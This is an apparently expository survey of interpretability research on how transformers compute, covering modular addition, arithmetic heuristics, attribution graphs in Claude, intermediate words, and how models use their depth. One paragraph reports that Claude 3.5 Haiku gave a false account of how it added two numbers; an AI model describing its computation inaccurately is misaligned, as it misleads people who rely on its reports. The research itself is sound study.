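Nanda and colleagues tested this account with ablations, which remove or overwrite part of a network's activity. If the account is right, the network should need all five frequencies and no others. Removing any one of the five from the output scores clearly increased the loss, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing everything except the five reduced the loss by 70%, so the rest was mostly noise.

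The intermediate results passed a similar test. If the account is right, the MLP's activity should contain the cosine and sine of w(a + b) for each of the five frequencies, ten directions in all. When the researchers kept only the activity along these directions, the loss fell by half. When they removed that activity and kept the rest, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers the same probability. Replacing 433 of the 512 MLP units with simple formulas made of cosines and sines raised the loss by only 3% and did not change accuracy.

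These ablations also show what happened during the long wait before generalisation. Nanda and colleagues tested the network at each stage of training with only the five frequencies, and on the training pairs without them. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised and hardly used the frequencies. Between 1,400 and 9,400, it relied on them increasingly, although its accuracy on new pairs barely moved. During this phase, its weights held much of the algorithm alongside the memorised answers, which still interfered. From then until about 14,000, weight decay removed the memorised solution, and accuracy on new pairs jumped. Without weight decay or some similar pressure towards small weights, the networks never generalised.

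The method is an algorithm by any reasonable standard, but a narrow one, because the network stores a position for each of the 113 numbers and cannot represent a 114th. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that some training settings lead to a different mechanism, and that networks without attention use as many frequencies as they can, which would be 56 here. It proposes that a more abstract algorithm covers all these cases. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) argues that two-layer networks find the frequencies during training through a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which chance differences in the initial weights give some frequencies a head start.

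### Rules of thumb for ordinary arithmetic

General-purpose language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four of these models (two sizes of Llama3, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J) complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They replaced one component's activity at a time with its activity on a different prompt, and measured how far this moved the model towards the other prompt's answer. In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads bring the two numbers and the operation to the last token. The MLPs in the second half of the model then build the answer. About 200 units in each of these layers, or 1.5%, are enough for each operation.

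Most of these units follow simple rules. One is active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Other units respond when the first number is even, or when one of the numbers falls in a certain range. Each unit is a key-value pair of the kind Geva and colleagues described, with a pattern of numbers as the key and plausible answers as the value. No unit needs to identify the answer alone, and the table shows how three invented rules could together single out 158.

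| Rule | 148 | 157 | 158 | 168 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer between 150 and 180 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Answer between 130 and 165 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Answer ends in 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". They matched 91% of the important units to at least one type of rule, then tested these labels by switching off all the units of one type. Accuracy on sums to which the rule applied fell by an average of 29% from an initial 95%, and accuracy on other sums fell by less. Several rules support each answer, which limited the drop. In Pythia, accuracy fell close to zero when they switched off just 25 units per layer whose rules applied to the sum.

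The model's errors also fit the idea that it relies on rules of thumb. The sums it got wrong had slightly more relevant units than the ones it got right, but those units gave the correct answer less total support. Some failed to respond when they should have and others supported the right number only weakly, which are weaknesses that an algorithm for subtraction does not have.

Nikankin and colleagues followed Pythia through training and found no sign that the rules had replaced an earlier method. The rules accumulated gradually and accounted for most of the model's success at arithmetic from the earliest version that could do it. Pythia showed no late switch like the one in modular addition, where an algorithm replaced a table.

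The labels depend on human judgement, because the researchers chose the types of rule by looking at plots of each unit's activity. The result may also depend on how these models divide text into tokens. Llama3 represents every whole number up to 1,000 as a single token, so its input doesn't contain the separate digits that the school method works on. Nikankin and colleagues accept that a model with one token per digit might work differently.

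### Intermediate steps in Claude

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found something more organised in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from the AI company Anthropic, where they work. Because superposition makes single units hard to interpret, they trained a substitute for the MLPs with 30 million features, each active on few inputs. The companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, explains how they used this substitute to draw a graph of which features affect which others on a given prompt. They tested the graph by changing the same features in the original model.

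For 36 + 59, the graph has two parallel pathways. In the approximate pathway, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. The other pathway handles only the last digits, and a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" leads to one for sums ending in 5. The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95. This method needs no carrying, but the approximate pathway must be accurate to within 5. If it gave 89 instead of 92, the closest number ending in 5 would be 85.

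The model also uses the feature for 6 plus 9 outside written sums, much as a program reuses a subroutine. The feature was active when the model completed a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* with the year 1995. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, and its last digit comes from 9 plus 6. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the model produced 1998. In a prompt with (4 + 5) × 3, features for 4 plus 5 supplied the 9 for the multiplication.

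Both studies found parts that respond to ranges of numbers and parts that respond to particular digits or remainders. Nikankin and colleagues describe an unordered collection of these parts, while Lindsey and colleagues describe two pathways with intermediate results. This difference could come from the models or from the tools used to study them. The two-pathway method is close to an algorithm for two-digit numbers, but each step recalls a stored fact, and nothing in the method would extend it to numbers of arbitrary length.

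The model's description of its method was false. When the researchers asked how it had got 95, it answered that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens, but the graph for the sum contained no such steps. Models learn to explain arithmetic from explanations in their training text, separately from learning to do it, so a model's explanation is weak evidence of how it computed the answer.

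The clearest chain of steps appeared when the model completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but not the features for capitals. Replacing the Texas features with those for California changed the answer to "Sacramento". The graph also contained a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the chain works alongside a memorised association.

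A similar swap of features worked across languages. The model can give the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and 20 of the 27 features in the shared part of the three graphs were active in all three. Replacing the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym", taken from an English prompt, produced a suitable synonym in each language. The operation, the word and the language could each be changed separately, which would not be possible if the model relied on a template for a particular sentence.

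When writing rhyming verse, the model sometimes plans the last word of a line before starting it, rather than only matching the latest words. Given a line that ended in "grab it", the model wrote a second line that ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed words in the middle of the line as well as the last one. In 25 other poems, the researchers activated the features for a different word at the line break, and the new line ended in that word 70% of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model does not always plan or because their features miss some words.

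### Words that the model does not write

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues described a simpler way to read intermediate results. For each layer, they measured how small changes to the residual stream affect the scores of tokens at the current and later positions, then averaged these effects over 1,000 texts. This gives every token in the vocabulary a direction in the residual stream. Activity along the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely to produce "spider", immediately or later.

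The directions also reveal words that the model uses but never writes. When the prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the direction for "spider" was active in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced it with the direction for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6.

Across a set of similar prompts, exchanging the intermediate word, such as "spider", took effect earlier than exchanging the answer, such as "8", by about 17% of the model's depth. If the direction for "spider" merely contained some of the direction for "8", both exchanges should take effect in the same layers. The intermediate results of longer calculations also appear in order. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Claude Opus 4.5 had 21 as its top-ranked word about 71% of the way through its layers. The next result, 42, replaced it about 8% later,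 and the answer, 49, followed in the final layers.

Only some of what the model does depends on these words. Gurnee and colleagues gave it passages in Spanish and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, and it still detected an inserted French sentence. The model must therefore also represent the language in another form, which it uses to continue text. In the layers the researchers studied, the word-like part accounted for at most 10% of the variance in the model's activity.

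These results suggest that a large language model can do two things that the debate tends to treat as alternatives. It continues text through a large amount of processing that no list of words describes, and it answers some questions in a sequence of steps. Each of these steps may still be a stored association, such as the one between spiders and eight legs, but the chain does more than a single association because the result of one step becomes the input to the next.

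In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) found similar evidence in two very large models from other developers, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, both with public weights. On questions such as the sum of two elements' atomic numbers, they could read both numbers and the sum from the residual stream. When DeepSeek V3 answered incorrectly, the two numbers were usually still there but the sum was missing, so it had recalled the facts but failed to add them. Moving the stored activity from one question to another also pushed the model towards the first question's answer.

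### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

A model can also predict very well without having learned the rule that produced its data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer that predicted the paths of planets with high accuracy. These paths follow from Newton's law of gravitation, in which the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses and falls with the square of the distance between them. They tested whether the model had learned anything equivalent to this law.

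Their test gives a trained model a little data from a new but related task and examines how the model extrapolates. The new task was to predict the force on a planet. A model that already represented Newton's law should need only a little data to apply it. When Vafa and colleagues fitted a formula to the transformer's predictions of force, the formula made no physical sense. The method resembles Morrison's proposal to identify a network's algorithm by how easily the network learns other mappings. The test also has practical value, because models that did better on it also did better when the researchers retrained them for new tasks that depended on the same underlying rules.

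Johannes Kepler accurately described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them. A network that had learned Kepler's geometry would also predict paths well and fail a test about forces, so the experiment does not show that the model matches stored orbits. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) makes this comparison and notes that the force was missing even from a model about the size of GPT-2 trained on 20 billion tokens, for reasons that were still unclear. The experiment does show that accurate prediction is not enough to conclude that a network has found a system's law, even when that law is very short.

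### How much of a model these methods explain

The studies report their success in different ways, so their figures are not directly comparable.

| Study | Model | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda and colleagues | One-layer transformer | Variance in the output scores explained by the formula | 95% |
| Nikankin and colleagues | Llama3-8B | Performance that remains when only the arithmetic circuit varies with the prompt | 96% |
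| Gurnee and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Two-step questions on which exchanging the intermediate word gave the predicted answer | 70% |
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Prompts on which the graphs gave satisfying insight | about 25% |

Only the first figure covers everything the network does, because the researchers could check all 12,769 possible inputs. The second applies to short sums that the model already answered correctly. It also measures whether the researchers found the right components, which is a lower standard than explaining what those components compute. The remaining two come from large models, and Lindsey and colleagues say that even their successful cases capture a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. They also chose which cases to present, so their examples show that certain mechanisms exist but not how common they are.

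Interventions on large models also have weaknesses. To switch the model from "opposite" to "synonym", Lindsey and colleagues had to activate the synonym features at six times their normal strength, and such unusually strong activity might affect the model differently from normal activity. Their graphs also treat attention as fixed. The features for "opposite" seem to act here partly by changing which tokens the model attends to, and the graph cannot show this.

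Finding an algorithm in a small model shows that gradient descent can learn such an algorithm, under conditions that may be unusual, but it does not show that a large model learns one too. The network for modular addition had a single task, was trained repeatedly on the same few thousand pairs, and needed weight decay to discard what it had memorised. Nanda and colleagues warn that larger models solve harder tasks with more and larger circuits.

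Addition is the best available comparison between small networks and language models, and the results from small networks transfer only in part. Nikankin and colleagues cite earlier work that found wave-like features in pretrained models too, but they consider these features only one of many components. The findings on induction heads have transferred better, since heads with the same copying behaviour appear in models thousands of times larger than those in which researchers first traced them. Researchers could not have predicted either outcome from the small models alone.

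Failing to find an algorithm also doesn't show that there is none. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the directions associated with small numbers written as words, the model's answers often didn't change. They suggest that the model may calculate with small numbers outside this set of directions, or may represent them in directions that don't line up with any single word.

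## How language models use their layers, and how deep they should be

In Claude Opus 4.5, the intermediate results of a short calculation appeared one after another in successive layers. Such examples do not show how a model uses most of its depth. The chains that researchers have traced inside language models usually have two or three steps, while Meta's Llama 3.1 70B (2024) has 80 layers. Across 132 models on a public leaderboard, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, found that deeper models tended to perform better, even after controlling for other measures of size. They then tested whether deeper models carry out more steps or spread the same steps over more layers.

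### What each layer contributes

Most of the tests used Llama 3.1 70B and only ten problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. One measure of a layer's contribution is the length of the vector it adds to the residual stream, divided by the length of the stream. This ratio was fairly steady in the first half of the model, dropped sharply around the middle and rose again in the last few layers.

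The direction of the updates changed at about the same point. An update that points the same way as the residual stream strengthens what is there, one that points the opposite way erases it, and one at right angles adds something new. Much of the first half of the layers tended to erase what was in the stream, while the second half mostly strengthened it. Superposition makes this interpretation less certain, because features that share directions can also cause an update to line up with the stream.

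Csordás and colleagues tested whether later layers depend on a given layer by skipping it (passing the residual stream to the next layer unchanged) and measuring how much every later layer's update changed. Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed the later updates considerably, while skipping one in the second half changed them much less, even though it affected the model's next-token prediction about as much. The late layers therefore matter, but they work largely independently of one another.

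A variant of this test checked whether the model reuses intermediate results at later tokens. Attention makes this possible, so a useful result at one token should affect the tokens after it. The researchers skipped a layer only for the tokens up to some position, then measured the effect on the rest of the text. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model had almost no effect on these later tokens, except for a few layers at the very top.

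They also used the logit lens, which applies the model's final scoring weights to the residual stream at every layer to get a provisional prediction at each depth. These predictions began to approach the final one around the middle of the model. Together, the tests suggest that the first half gathers information and builds on it, while the second half mostly adjusts the probabilities of the next token.

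The same pattern appears in models that do not predict text. Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues ran similar tests on 26 protein language models from seven families in *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026). Some of these models predict the next amino acid, while others fill in hidden amino acids or remove noise. In most of them, skipping many late layers hardly changed the rest of the computation, and the effect was usually clearer in larger models. Left-to-right prediction therefore cannot be the only cause. The main exception was ESM3, which also learns from protein structure and function. Its least influential layers were mostly at the start.

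### Whether harder problems use more layers

If each step of a solution needs the result of the previous one, longer problems should occupy more layers. Csordás and colleagues tested this with MQuAKE, a set of questions that require a known number of linked facts, and MATH, a set of maths problems graded by difficulty. They summarised where in the model the important work happened with a depth score:

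d = (1·e₁ + 2·e₂ + … + L·e_L) / (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_L)

Here L is the number of layers and eᵢ is the effect on later tokens of skipping layer i. If only layers 10 and 30 mattered, and mattered equally, the score would be 20. If layer 30 mattered three times as much as layer 10, it would be 25. The score did not rise with the number of linked facts or with the difficulty of the maths.

They also examined single prompts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. At a chosen layer, they replaced one token's residual stream with an average one to test whether later layers still depended on that token. In an arithmetic problem with several operations, every number mattered until about the middle of the model, so the model appeared to process them all at the same depth. If it had worked through the operations in order, it would have depended on the later numbers deeper into the model.

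The last test compared two Qwen 2.5 models, one with 1.5 billion weights and 28 layers and the other with 14 billion weights and 48 layers. Csordás and colleagues fitted a linear map from every layer of the small model to every layer of the large one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, such as the middle of one model with the middle of the other. If the large model used its extra layers for new kinds of computation, those layers should have been hard to predict from the small model. They conclude that the deeper model spreads the same computation over more layers.

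This evidence has gaps. The depth scores used only 20 examples for each number of facts or level of difficulty. A hard maths problem may also not need many layers at any step, because its written solution may be a long series of easy steps. An average prediction error can hide a small but important part of a layer's activity. For example, a linear map could predict most of a layer well and still miss the word-like part of Claude's activity, because that part was small.

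The tests on Llama can be reconciled with the two-step inference from Dallas to Texas to Austin that Lindsey and colleagues traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku, because two steps could easily fit into the first half of a model without changing an average over all layers. The longer calculation in Claude Opus 4.5 is harder to reconcile with composition stopping halfway, because even its first intermediate result was strongest well past the middle. The halfway point in Llama 3.1 may therefore not apply to other models.

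Training also affects how models use their layers. When Csordás and colleagues trained transformers with 244 million weights from scratch on maths problems, later steps used later layers in the examples they examined. This pattern was stronger when the models learned to predict only the answers and not the questions, which are mostly unpredictable. That change also raised a standard transformer's accuracy from 41% to 48% on multiplication and division problems longer than those in training. The gain was larger in a looped transformer, which applies the same layers repeatedly. Retraining an existing Llama model on maths mostly did not make later steps use later layers. Transformers can therefore use depth for successive steps, but training on general text seems to encourage this less.

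### Composition, smooth change or averaging

*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways a model could use its layers. In composition, each layer performs a different step on the results of earlier layers, as in the networks that learned the Random Hierarchy Model. In smooth dynamics, the layers follow a continuous path in small steps, as a computer can trace an orbit with many short straight lines. In averaging, many layers make rough estimates of the same correction, and their errors partly cancel.

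Under composition, simple inputs should stop changing early, and a deeper model should add new steps after those of a shallower one. Under the other two regimes, most layers should make small, even updates that shrink as the number of layers grows. Liu and colleagues tested these predictions by measuring the angle between the residual stream before and after each layer. In Pythia-410m, a small open model, the first and last layers turned the stream by almost 90°. The middle layers turned it by similar, much smaller angles for 99.6% of tokens. The remaining 0.4%, which stopped changing early, were usually the first tokens of documents. Across Pythia models, the average angle in the middle layers was roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers.

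These results are evidence against composition in most of the layers. They are also evidence against smooth dynamics, because consecutive updates along a smooth path would point in nearly the same direction, and the measured updates were only weakly related in direction.

The researchers then estimated how much depth lowers a language model's prediction loss, using the formula

L = c_m/m^α_m + c_ℓ/ℓ^α_ℓ + c_D/D^α_D + L₀

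where m is the width, ℓ is the depth, D is the number of training tokens and L₀ is the loss that would remain with unlimited width, depth and data. They fitted it to about 200 reconstructed data points from Chinchilla, a 2022 study in which DeepMind trained models of many sizes. The exponents were 0.98 ± 0.08 for width, 1.2 ± 0.3 for depth and 0.30 ± 0.01 for data. The width exponent agrees with the inverse-width error that superposition predicts. With a depth exponent of 1, doubling the number of layers would halve the depth term, but not the whole loss.

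If the layers averaged out each other's errors, the loss would fall as 1/ℓ, an exponent of 1, where ℓ is the number of layers. Each layer would contribute 1/ℓ of the final correction, with an error of about 1/ℓ. If these errors are independent, they add up to about √ℓ × 1/ℓ = 1/√ℓ. The loss near its minimum grows with the square of the error, so it falls as 1/ℓ. If the layers instead took steps along a smooth path, the error of each step would be only about 1/ℓ². Independent errors of this size add up to about 1/ℓ^1.5, which gives a loss of about 1/ℓ³.

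Liu and colleagues tested this reasoning by training small networks of 6 to 48 layers to imitate a network of 128 layers. By the end of training, the exponent approached 3 if all 128 layers had the same weights, which makes the path smooth, but stayed near 1 if the layers had independent weights. The exponent of 1.2 ± 0.3 for language models is much closer to the value for averaging, but networks on the smooth path also had exponents near 1 before training finished. The case for averaging therefore also depends on the angles between updates.

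Liu and colleagues assumed the formula because it agrees with earlier theories and fits the data with an average error of 0.4%, and they acknowledge that some other mechanism could produce the same exponent. They also allow for a weaker form of composition, in which groups of layers do different jobs and averaging happens within each group. When they traced how Pythia-12b completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", they found that one group of layers retrieved information about the Space Needle and a later group extracted the city. If so, an 80-layer model could carry out a few successive steps, each spread over many layers, which would explain both the traced chains and the even updates.

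A follow-up paper offers one reason why layers might average. Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling from Nonlinearity in Attention*, trained small attention models on lists of inputs with labels. In the harder of two tasks, a model had to find the two listed inputs most similar to a new one and average their labels. Without softmax, attention could not single out the relevant inputs, and the loss stopped improving after one or two layers. With softmax, it kept falling in inverse proportion to depth until it approached a plateau. For the softmax models, the researchers derived the exact formula

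loss = C + (A − C)/ℓ

where A is the average squared error of a single layer's prediction, and C is the average product of two different layers' errors, which measures the error they share. If A is 0.05 and C is 0.01, the loss is 0.02 with 4 layers and 0.011 with 40. More layers reduce only the part of the error that differs between them.

The formula follows partly from the models' design. Every layer reads the same unchanged list and adds 1/ℓ of a prediction, so the output is an average whatever the model learns. Peng and colleagues found similar signs in versions closer to ordinary transformers. Their work explains why averaging would help once softmax attention can find the relevant tokens, but it is weaker evidence that large language models work this way.

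### Why layers can look redundant

Neighbouring layers of a residual network look alike even if each does something different. Suppose every layer adds a vector of the same length at right angles to all the earlier ones. After 40 layers, the residual stream is √40, or about 6.3, times as long as a single update. The next update turns it by only 9°, so the cosine similarity between the states before and after that update is 0.99.

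Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, defined a measure of how many distinguishable states the residual stream passes through, based on the similarity between every pair of layers. For L layers with unrelated updates, the measure equals 2L/(L + 1), which is always less than 2. Models with at least 7 billion weights and between 32 and 64 layers scored between 1.15 and 2.30. These low scores don't show that a model uses only one or two layers, because a model in which every layer added something new would also score below 2. Fifteen of the sixteen models they tested scored below the value for unrelated updates, mostly because their layers' updates were correlated.

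This objection weakens any argument that relies only on the similarity of layers, but it applies less to the other results. Unrelated updates of equal length would make the relative contribution of layers in Llama decline gradually, not drop suddenly in the middle. In the Pythia models, they would make the average angle fall in proportion to 1/√ℓ, so doubling the depth would reduce it by about 30% rather than by half. The layer-skipping tests avoid the objection because they measure effects instead of similarity.

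Removing layers seems to be the most direct test of redundancy. As Csordás and colleagues recount, *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024) reported that removing half of a model's layers had little effect on scores on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects. However, removing them damaged performance on maths. Which layers look safe to remove also depends on the test. In *No Free Swap*, Garcia (2026) compared a replacement test, which overwrites one layer with a copy of another, with an interchange test, which swaps two layers. The two tests can disagree even for simple operations. Swapping "add 3" and "add 5" leaves the result unchanged, at 8 more than the input, but replacing "add 3" with a second "add 5" makes it 10 more.

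In GPT-2 Medium, the replacement and interchange tests largely agreed about which layers were similar. In Qwen3-8B, removing the layers chosen by the interchange test did several times less damage than removing those chosen by the replacement test. In Llama-3.1-8B, both methods did about equally well. Choosing layers by the similarity of their activity can also mislead. In Qwen3-8B, removing the layer chosen by centred kernel alignment, which measures this similarity, raised perplexity (e to the power of the loss) by 9.6%, compared with 2.5% for the layer chosen by the interchange test.

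Garcia measured the damage on one collection of text, in a single-author preprint, but the results raise a possibility that the three regimes leave out. If layers can trade places but not replace each other, they add different things, and the order doesn't matter. Strict composition would make the order important, while if layers were averaging estimates of the same correction, replacing one with another would be fairly harmless. Associations stored across layers would behave in this way, and the key-value memories in MLPs are obvious candidates.

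### Where normalisation sits

The weak late layers may be a side effect of a design choice. Transformers use normalisation, which rescales a token's vector to a standard length. Let x be the residual stream, F an attention or MLP block, and N normalisation. The two main designs are

pre-normalisation: new x = x + F(N(x))

post-normalisation: new x = N(x + F(x))

The original transformer used post-normalisation, but most current language models use pre-normalisation. With pre-normalisation, the residual stream grows as layers add to it, while the input to each block stays the same length. A late layer can therefore change the stream much only if its weights grow, which weight decay discourages. *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that, as a result, late layers nearly copy their input to their output. It proposes scaling down the normalised values in later layers to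 limit the stream's growth.

Post-normalisation prevents the growth but makes deep models hard to train, because the gradient shrinks as it passes back through the blocks (Chen and Wei, 2026, *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*). If x and F(x) have the same length and are at right angles, their sum is √2 times as long as either, so normalisation divides it by √2. The gradient is also divided by √2 as it passes back along the residual path. After 64 blocks, only about one four-billionth of it remains, so the early layers receive almost no training signal.

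Their alternative, called KEEL, multiplies the residual stream by a number α before adding the block's output:

new x = N(αx + F(N(x)))

Each block now multiplies the gradient by α/√(α² + 1). If α equals the total number of blocks, 64 blocks shrink the gradient by less than 1% in total. Chen and Wei, of ByteDance, compared KEEL with pre-normalisation at four depths. They count attention and MLP blocks separately, so their 1,024 "layers" are 512 transformer layers as counted here. The table gives the average score on 14 benchmarks and the GSM8K score, both in per cent.

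| Transformer layers | Average, pre-normalisation | Average, KEEL | GSM8K, pre-normalisation | GSM8K, KEEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 37.9 | 39.6 | 9.6 | 12.9 |
| 64 | 45.3 | 46.5 | 22.4 | 28.0 |
| 256 | 54.3 | 58.1 | 45.6 | 49.8 |
| 512 | 57.9 | 60.9 | 49.8 | 58.6 |

KEEL's advantage was larger in the two deepest models. This supports the view that pre-normalisation limits what very deep models gain from their layers, although better scores are only indirect evidence about what the late layers compute. Comparing the rows does not isolate the effect of depth, because the deeper models also had more weights.

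Chen and Wei also compared models of the same size, about 3 billion weights. With pre-normalisation, a model with 256 layers and a width of 1,024 averaged 52.3, and one with 64 layers and a width of 2,048 averaged 52.2. The wide model had a lower training loss, but the deep one did better on GSM8K and MMLU. A deep KEEL model averaged 55.5. The comparison didn't include a wide KEEL model, so it is unclear how much of that lead came from depth and how much from KEEL.

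### Dividing a fixed number of weights

The number of weights in a transformer grows with its depth times the square of its width, so the same number of weights can make a few wide layers or many narrow ones. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found that this choice hardly affected the loss within a wide range. A model with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 had a loss within 3% of one with 48 layers and a width of 1,600.

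Fahim and Karim (2026), in *The Depth Delusion*, argue that the choice does matter and that current models are too deep. They trained 30 transformers with between 27 million and 7 billion weights. At a width of 512, a 24-layer model had a loss of 3.468, slightly worse than the 3.435 of a 16-layer model with fewer weights. The table shows their results for different shapes at two larger sizes.

| About 1.1 billion weights | Loss | About 3 billion weights | Loss |
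|---|---|---|---|
| 12 layers | 2.847 | 16 layers | 2.553 |
| 24 layers | 2.821 | 24 layers | 2.534 |
| 48 layers | 2.839 | 40 layers | 2.519 |
| 64 layers | 2.897 | 56 layers | 2.585 |
| 80 layers | 2.978 | 72 layers | 2.681 |

Fahim and Karim tested only two shapes at 7 billion weights. The 32-layer model reached a loss of 2.298 and the 64-layer model reached 2.417, although the deeper model also had 7% fewer weights. They conclude that the best depth grows as C^0.12 and the best width as C^0.34, where C is the amount of training computation.

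Sun and colleagues reached a very different conclusion from 152 model shapes at twelve sizes, from 0.3 million to 50 million weights. The best depth they tested rose from 6 layers at the smallest size to 20 at 10 million weights and 40 at 50 million. Their fitted curve puts the best depth at

5.3 × (N/1,000,000)^0.46

where N is the number of weights. Depth then grows faster than width, which rises only as N^0.27.

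The exponents 0.12 and 0.46 are not directly comparable, because the first relates depth to computation (C) and the second relates it to the number of weights (N). By Fahim and Karim's figures, N grows as C^(0.12 + 2 × 0.34), or C^0.80, so their best depth grows as about N^0.15. Liu and colleagues' formula gives a third estimate. If the error from limited width is inversely proportional to width, and the error from limited depth is inversely proportional to depth, the best width and depth both grow as N^(1/3).

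| Study | Basis | Growth of the best depth | Increase for 100 times as many weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fahim and Karim | 30 models, up to 7 billion weights | N^0.15 | 2.0 times |
| Liu and colleagues | Formula fitted to about 200 Chinchilla data points | N^0.33 | 4.6 times |
| Sun and colleagues | 152 shapes, up to 50 million weights | N^0.46 | 8.3 times |

Fahim and Karim's models are closer in size to those that companies deploy, but their exponent is poorly supported. They report 0.12, but their formula gives 0.28 with the values they use. The derivation also assumes that models are shallow enough to avoid any penalty for depth. Under that assumption, the predicted loss depends only on the total number of weights, so no shape is better than another. Their measurements do not determine the exponent either. The best tested depth was 24 layers at 1.1 billion weights, 40 at 3 billion and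 32 at 7 billion. The first two values imply that the best depth grows as about N^0.50, while the first and last imply N^0.16.

Their claim that GPT-3 and Llama 3 70B are about four times too deep relies on another formula, which sets the greatest useful depth at 2.43 times the natural logarithm of the width. The best model at 3 billion weights has a width of 2,432, so the formula gives a limit of 19 layers, less than half of the 40 it has.

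They also trained each shape only once and used the same peak learning rate for all shapes. Chen and Wei's results suggest that sharing a learning rate could easily affect the comparison. Doubling the peak learning rate of their deep pre-normalisation model raised its average score from 49.4 to 52.3. At the lower rate, which they used for the wide model, the deep model would have appeared clearly worse than the wide one instead of equal to it.

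Sun and colleagues tested many more shapes at each size, so their exponent describes their own models more reliably. But those models were tiny and processed text one byte at a time, with at most 256 bytes of context. Working with bytes might require extra layers, because the model first has to assemble them into words. The researchers did not tune training separately for each depth, and they do not offer their result as a rule for large models. Extending their curve to 7 billion weights would give a best depth of about 310 layers.

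The estimates differ so much partly because the loss changes very little near the best shape. At 1.1 billion weights, Fahim and Karim's models with 12, 24 and 48 layers had losses within 1% of one another, consistent with what Kaplan and colleagues had found. Small differences in training can therefore move the apparent optimum a long way. The evidence supports increasing both depth and width as models grow and avoiding extreme shapes, but it doesn't establish a precise exponent.

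### Tasks on which depth pays

All these comparisons use the average loss over ordinary text, where many tokens can be predicted without a long calculation. A benefit confined to difficult problems would hardly affect this average. That would explain why Chen and Wei's deep model did better on GSM8K than a wide model, even though the wide model had a lower training loss.

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) found a much clearer benefit from depth in *Physics of Language Models: Part 2.1*. They trained transformers from scratch on artificial maths word problems in which some quantities depend on others, so they could control the number of steps in each solution. A model with 16 layers and a width of 576 solved longer problems than one with 4 layers and a width of 1,920, even though the shallower model had more than twice as many weights.

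The models needed so much depth, even though they wrote out their solutions step by step, because they had to work out which quantities the answer depended on before writing the first step. This let them avoid useless calculations. For example, a question might ask for Ann's apples, which depend on Ben's, which depend on Cal's. Ye and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect from each layer whether a given quantity was necessary. For quantities further from the question, such as Cal's apples, the classifiers succeeded only in later layers. This is the relation between depth and number of steps that the tests on Llama did not show. As with the maths models that Csordás and colleagues trained from scratch, it appeared in models trained only on such problems.

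The deepest networks to show a large benefit from depth come from reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error. Networks in this field typically have two to five layers. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Javali and colleagues (2025) used up to 1,024. Their simulated robots had to reach goals without demonstrations or rewards. The networks learned which states tend to follow a given state and action by distinguishing a run's real future states from states from other runs. They used ordinary layers of units with residual connections and normalisation, which are much simpler than transformer layers.

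The deeper networks performed 2 to 50 times as well as the usual shallow ones, depending on the task. For a simulated humanoid, increasing the depth from 4 to 8 layers at a width of 256 helped more than increasing the width to 2,048 at a depth of 4. With 4 layers, the humanoid threw itself towards the goal, and with 16 it walked upright. With 256 layers, it learned to vault over the walls of a maze. The benefit depended on the training method, since standard reinforcement learning algorithms gained little from more than 4 layers.

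Some of these improvements came suddenly at a particular depth, whereas averaging over similar layers should produce steady gains. This suggests that the extra layers let the networks learn something new. However, a steady gain in accuracy could also be enough to make a robot walk instead of fall, so a sudden improvement in behaviour does not by itself show that the layers were carrying out successive steps.

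## What a fixed number of layers cannot compute

A trained network's depth stays the same however long the problem is. Llama 3.1 70B uses 80 layers whether the prompt is ten words or ten thousand. This is one reason people describe a trained network as a fixed function that can only match patterns. "Fixed" has three meanings here, and only one of them limits what a network can compute.

### Three senses of "fixed"

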